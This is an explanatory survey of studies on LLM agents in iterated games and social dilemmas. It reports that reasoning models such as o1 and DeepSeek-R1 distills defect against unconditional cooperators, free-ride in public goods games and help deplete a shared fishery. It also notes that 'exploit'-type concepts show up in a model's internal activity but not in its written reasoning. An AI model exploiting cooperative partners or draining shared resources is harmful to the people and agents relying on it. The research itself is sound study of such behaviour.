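Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 a forecast of its partner's moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) instead follows a model as it forms its own forecast. The model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the small reasoning model that sustained the fishery in the replication by Silverio et al.

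The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Its prompt included the last ten rounds and a stated 70% chance that the game would continue after each round, although every game lasted thirty rounds. The model was also told to think about what its opponent was likely to do and which action best served its own long-run interest. This instruction resembles SCoT with a selfish goal added.

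The model played 50 games against each of five scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit for tat, and one cooperated until the model first defected and then defected forever. The prompt never named the game or the opponent's strategy.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured what the model believed by splitting its reasoning in each round into sentences. They cut the reasoning off after every sentence, added a multiple-choice question about which of the five types the opponent was, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. They used a second question in the same way to measure the probability that the model would defect if it had to choose at that point.

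The table compares these probabilities before the model wrote its reasoning and after it finished. The researchers report the probability that the model takes the best action, which is defection against the first three opponents and cooperation against tit for tat. The table shows the probability of defection throughout instead. It leaves out the unforgiving opponent because the best action against it changes after the first defection.

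| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of defecting, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Tit for tat | 49% → 51% | 29% → 65% |

Before reasoning, the model leaned toward cooperation and treated all four opponents much alike. Reasoning made it more likely to defect against each, for reasons that varied by opponent.

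The model got better at identifying the unconditional cooperator and increasingly exploited it by defecting. In the first ten rounds, the model assigned the correct type an average probability of 0.65 and defected with probability 0.60. In the last ten, these figures were 1.0 and 0.98. In one published game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23, earning 136 points to its opponent's 21. If both had always cooperated, each would have earned 90.

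Defecting against tit for tat was a mistake even for a selfish player. With a 70% chance of another round, a player who always cooperates can expect 10 points against tit for tat, while one who always defects can expect about 7.3. The model's estimate of its opponent also got worse during the game, as the probability it assigned to the correct type fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten. The short history in the prompt partly explains this. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looked exactly like an opponent that always defects, and the prompt no longer showed that the model had defected first.

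Tirapongprasert and colleagues also blame the way the model reasons. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had made the correct one earlier in its reasoning. Tit for tat was the model's first guess, before it had written anything, in about half of all rounds against this opponent, so that figure sounds worse than it is. But the individual cases show the problem clearly. In round 17 of one game, the model first asked whether the opponent was playing tit for tat, then worried that the opponent was punishing and exploiting it, and defected.

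The same worry was detectable in the model's internal activity before it appeared in the text. The researchers used activity in the model's intermediate layers to estimate which words it was inclined to produce. In that round, "exploit" and related words showed up in these estimates 605 tokens before the model wrote anything of the kind. Across all games, words such as "sucker", "naive" and "vulnerable" appeared in the estimates early in the reasoning and then faded. In about 97% of the rounds where they appeared, the model wrote none of them.

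#### Is the belief the cause?

The timing suggests that the model settles on a belief before it settles on a move. Against the unconditional cooperator, the belief reached its final value at a median of 40% of the way through the reasoning, while the choice of move settled at 98%. Changes in the belief also helped predict later changes in the move better than the reverse, and this difference was largest for the two opponents that were easiest to identify. In one round, the belief stabilized when the model noted that the opponent had always cooperated whatever the model did, and the probability of defecting rose sharply within about five sentences.

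None of this proves that the belief caused the defection. The sentence in that round contains both the evidence for the belief and a reason to defect, so the belief could have come before the defection without causing it.

In one part of the study, Tirapongprasert and colleagues intervened on the reasoning by deleting single sentences and measuring how much the model's predictions for the later sentences changed. This is causal evidence that the written reasoning affects what follows it. They propose, as future work, giving the model a false belief about its opponent and checking whether it then chooses differently, which would test whether its beliefs affect its moves. They describe beliefs as guiding the decision without being its only cause. The questions may also have created some of what they measured, because a model that has to pick one of five labels will favor one even if it wasn't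 using any of them.

### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

Reasoning can make a model less cooperative even without a history of play. The title of Li and Shirado (2025), *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, comes from a study of people in which those who decided quickly were more likely to cooperate. To see whether language models behave the same way, Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all. The experimenters double the contributions and divide them equally among the four, so a contributor gets back only 50 points from its own 100, but everyone ends up with 200 if all four contribute.

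Without extra reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 58%.

The researchers then compared four pairs of models in this game and two others. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can give away 100 points, and the partner then receives 200. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say. Each model played each game 100 times.

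| Without → with reasoning | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation | Public goods game, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

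Cooperation fell in all twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in a pair share most of their training, but GPT-4o and o1 were released seven months apart, so other changes in training could account for part of the gap between them. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because the researchers only switched on a setting, and cooperation in the two dilemmas fell by just 4 and 6 percentage points. The experiment with written steps isolates it equally well because it used only GPT-4o, and the drop was very large. Reasoning can evidently have a large effect on one model and hardly any on another.

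In the abstract of the conference version, Li and Shirado also write that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement". They measured norm enforcement by whether a model would give up points to punish an uncooperative player. When one player had taken points from another, o1 punished the taker in 59 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in 98. But DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 in the same situation, so "consistently" fits the results on cooperation better than those on punishment.

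#### What happens to the group

In a game played once, a model that keeps its points has understood the payoffs correctly. Repeated games better test whether reasoning does harm, because the group can lose what it would have earned by cooperating in later rounds. Li and Shirado formed groups of four from every combination of GPT-4o and o1, and each combination played a ten-round game 100 times. The first prompt described future interaction as uncertain, and each later prompt reported the previous round's choices.

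Groups of four GPT-4o players almost always contributed, while groups of four o1 players contributed about 20% of the time. The published earnings are 3,932 points for GPT-4o and 740 for o1. These figures fit a whole group's total gain over ten rounds, which is at most 4,000, so each GPT-4o player gained about 983 points and each o1 player about 185.

In mixed groups, the reasoning model, o1, earned more than its GPT-4o partners. If three GPT-4o players contribute and o1 does not, they end the round with 150 points each and o1 with 250. But GPT-4o's contributions declined over the rounds, and more steeply when the group contained more o1 players. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 95% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. Over time, o1 contributed more often among cooperative partners, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline.

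#### Groups that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which allowed rewards and punishments. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on a punishment took away three. The prompts stated no goal, and the agents couldn't talk.

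| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
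| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models at the top contributed more than the five reasoning versions below them. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, which only Llama matched. o1-mini's contributions declined during the game until cooperation collapsed. The difference between Llama and o1-mini remained when the researchers repeated the experiment on both with other payoffs and a more narrative prompt.

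More reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions, though. OpenAI's o3-mini has adjustable reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the effort setting increased. The highest setting had only one run, so this trend is uncertain, but this comparison is the closest the study comes to varying the amount of reasoning within a single model.

The extra contributions didn't make the group richer. The high-effort agents earned 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had all contributed nothing and left their sanctioning tokens unspent. Their contributions should have brought them about 47.5 tokens, so punishments must have cost them roughly 10 each. GPT-4o-mini also contributed a lot and earned less than o1-preview. The researchers' conclusion that ordinary models cooperate more is well supported by the contributions, but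 GPT-4o-mini is an exception to their claim of consistently higher payoffs.

### Reasoning in general, or reasoning about a partner?

These studies are about models that reason before acting, whereas SCoT prompts them specifically to predict the partner's move. The dictator game helps separate the two because the partner makes no choice, so there is nothing to predict. All four models still gave less with reasoning than without. Better predictions can't explain that decline, so something else about the reasoning must have made the models less generous, and it may have lowered cooperation in the other games too.

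In one trial, GPT-4o's written steps were to clarify the objective, work out the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compare them, and finally consider the uncertainty and protect its self-interest. The prompt only described the rules and stated that everything else, such as the best strategy, was uncertain. It didn't mention self-interest. Treating the question as a problem to solve seems to have led the model to adopt the goal that such problems usually have.

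Reasoning about partners can still influence the decision. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o1-mini justified contributing nothing by predicting that the others, who had been giving around 10 tokens, were unlikely to give more without sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort such explanations into categories. Arguments based on cooperation were 63 percentage points more common among agents whose cooperation grew than among those whose cooperation declined, while arguments based on free-riding and game-theoretic equilibrium were more common in the second group. Because these are the agents' own justifications, they don't establish what caused the choices. The ordinary models also did some reasoning, since every agent had to explain its decision.

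GPT-4 and people cooperated with each other slightly more often when GPT-4 used SCoT, whereas written reasoning made GPT-4o cooperate much less. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials to begin with, so no prompt could have raised its rate by much. It also played a single round with strangers, while GPT-4 played ten rounds with a person who could retaliate. Neither study compared a request for a prediction with an equally long request to reason about something else.

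Reasoning about others is easier to recommend in purely competitive games, where there is no cooperation to lose. *K-Level Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turns the economists' levels of reasoning into a prompting method in which a model simulates its rivals' next moves from their point of view before responding. It reports more accurate predictions and better play in competitive games, such as guessing a fraction of the group's average number. SCoT likewise raised models' earnings in the inspection game. But a method that helps a model predict a rival's moves also helps it recognize a partner it can safely exploit. Whether the model exploits that partner depends on its goal and on the game.

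### A greedy newcomer

The less cooperative agents described so far had reasoned more, but an agent can also start out greedy because of its instructions. Piatti and colleagues tested how cooperative agents deal with such a partner in GovSim, using GPT-4o, their best model. Four agents shared the resource for three months, which gave them time to settle on a sustainable way of harvesting. Then a fifth agent joined that hadn't seen the earlier months and had been prompted to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the welfare of the others. They ran this five times in each of the three versions of the simulation.

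| Measure | Without the newcomer | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted twelve months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Survival time in months | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average total harvest per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Efficiency | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Over-usage | 10.8% | 15.7% |

The survival rates correspond to 8 and 5 runs out of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). The fall in harvests by almost half and the loss of equality are stronger evidence that the newcomer did damage. Missing three harvests makes the newcomer's share smaller, but this alone would lower equality only to about 96 in a run where everyone otherwise takes equal shares for the whole year.

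If five runs lasted twelve months and the overall average was 6.6, the other ten lasted 3.9 months on average. Many of these groups must have lost the resource almost as soon as the newcomer arrived, and a few perhaps before, so they had little chance to persuade the newcomer to take less.

Persuasion worked in at least one run, where the newcomer took a very large harvest in month 4 but took less in the following months after the others objected in the discussion. GovSim's agents have no other defense, because they can't fine or exclude anyone, and taking more fish themselves would make the lake collapse sooner.

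#### Are universalizing agents easy to exploit?

An agent that asks what would happen if everyone took the same amount will hold back even when it knows that somebody else won't, so it seems easy to exploit. But Piatti and colleagues tested the universalization sentence and the newcomer in separate experiments, and no published study appears to have tested them together.

The rules of the simulation allow a rough estimate. Suppose four agents follow the sentence exactly, each taking a tenth of the current stock, and a fifth always takes three times that amount. The stock then shrinks by 40% every month. The limit in the sentence falls with it, so all five take less each month. The lake collapses after six harvests, by which time the greedy agent has caught about 72 tons and each of the others about 24.

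The greedy agent did much better than its partners, but it would have caught 120 tons over the year by keeping to the limit itself. A selfish agent that plans ahead should hold back until it expects the game to end, just as it should with partners who always take 10 tons each. Each ton it leaves in a lake below its maximum stock grows to two, and its four partners will take only 0.8 tons of that between them. The real danger is an agent that cares mainly about the current month and empties the lake at once.

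The universalization sentence might still make groups more vulnerable to a newcomer, because it gives agents a limit but no advice about those who exceed it. It might also help, since all four agents would know the correct limit and could quote it in the discussion. The nearest evidence comes from the mixed groups in Li and Shirado's experiment, where the generous GPT-4o players lost points to o1 but adapted by becoming less generous over time. An agent that follows a fixed rule from its prompt may be slower to protect itself. Sloev and Lianos's more cautious Kantian, whose contributions depend on what its partner contributes, would avoid this problem in their two-player game, but nobody appears to have turned that rule into a prompt for GovSim.

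### When thinking ahead sustains cooperation

Reasoning about a partner can also support cooperation if it includes how the partner will respond. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, show this with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro that bid for shares of a resource. Each agent's share equals its bid divided by the sum of all bids, and it pays what it bid. Suppose there are two agents and the whole resource is worth 2 points to each. If one bids x and the other bids y, the first earns

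2x / (x + y) − x.

When each agent chooses its best response to the other, both bid 0.5, share the resource equally, and earn 0.5 points. If both bid 0.1, they still share it equally, but each earns 0.9. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both do better if both bid low, but each can gain in a single round by bidding more. The best single-round response to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.21 points.

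Yao and colleagues tried prompts with different goals. Agents told to maximize their earnings in the current round only ended up at the selfish equilibrium. Agents told to maximize their total over many rounds recognized that the game was repeated, but they changed their bids slowly and experimented little. A third prompt added what the researchers call a key insight: if all bidders lower their bids by the same factor, they keep their shares and pay much less. Bids then fell, and in three successive trials of ten rounds the two agents approached the best joint result.

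In one of these games, the first agent had bid 0.1 and the second 0.2. The first noticed that it had received the smaller share, but that its 0.57 points were still more than the 0.50 it had earned at the start. It predicted that the second agent would drop to 0.1 after seeing its low bid, which would give both 0.90, so it kept its bid at 0.1. This prediction gave it a reason to pass up an immediate gain, since bidding 0.43 would have earned it about 0.94 in the next round if the second agent had bid 0.2 again.

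The agent had help with this plan, as the third prompt also told it to establish cooperation through low bids, signal its intention with a bid well below the equilibrium, match an opponent that bids low, and punish one that exploits it. Yao and colleagues describe the agents as tending to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that both sides can gain. Their second prompt, which included several rounds but neither the insight nor the instructions, produced no such clear result. They also didn't test the insight without the instructions. That test would have been informative because the insight is itself a form of universalization, in that it involves considering what would happen if everyone changed their bids in the same proportion.

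The cooperation was also conditional. From the agents' written reasoning and their moves, the researchers worked out a formula for the weight θ that an agent gives to the others' earnings in the next round. When an agent can see each opponent's moves, it is

θ = (rounds remaining / total rounds) × exp(−λE),

where E is how far the opponents exceeded the cooperative level in the last round and λ determines how strongly the agent reacts to this. The weight shrinks as the end of the game approaches and drops quickly after an opponent takes advantage. Yao and colleagues fitted the formula to behavior they had already observed, so it is a description that still needs testing on new games. It does fit an agent that cooperates because it expects cooperation to be returned, which makes it harder to exploit than one that follows a fixed limit.

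Such an agent needs to know what each opponent did. In games with more than two agents, the bidders approached the best joint result when they could see each other's individual bids but not when they could see only the total, perhaps because they couldn't then tell which opponent to match and which to punish.
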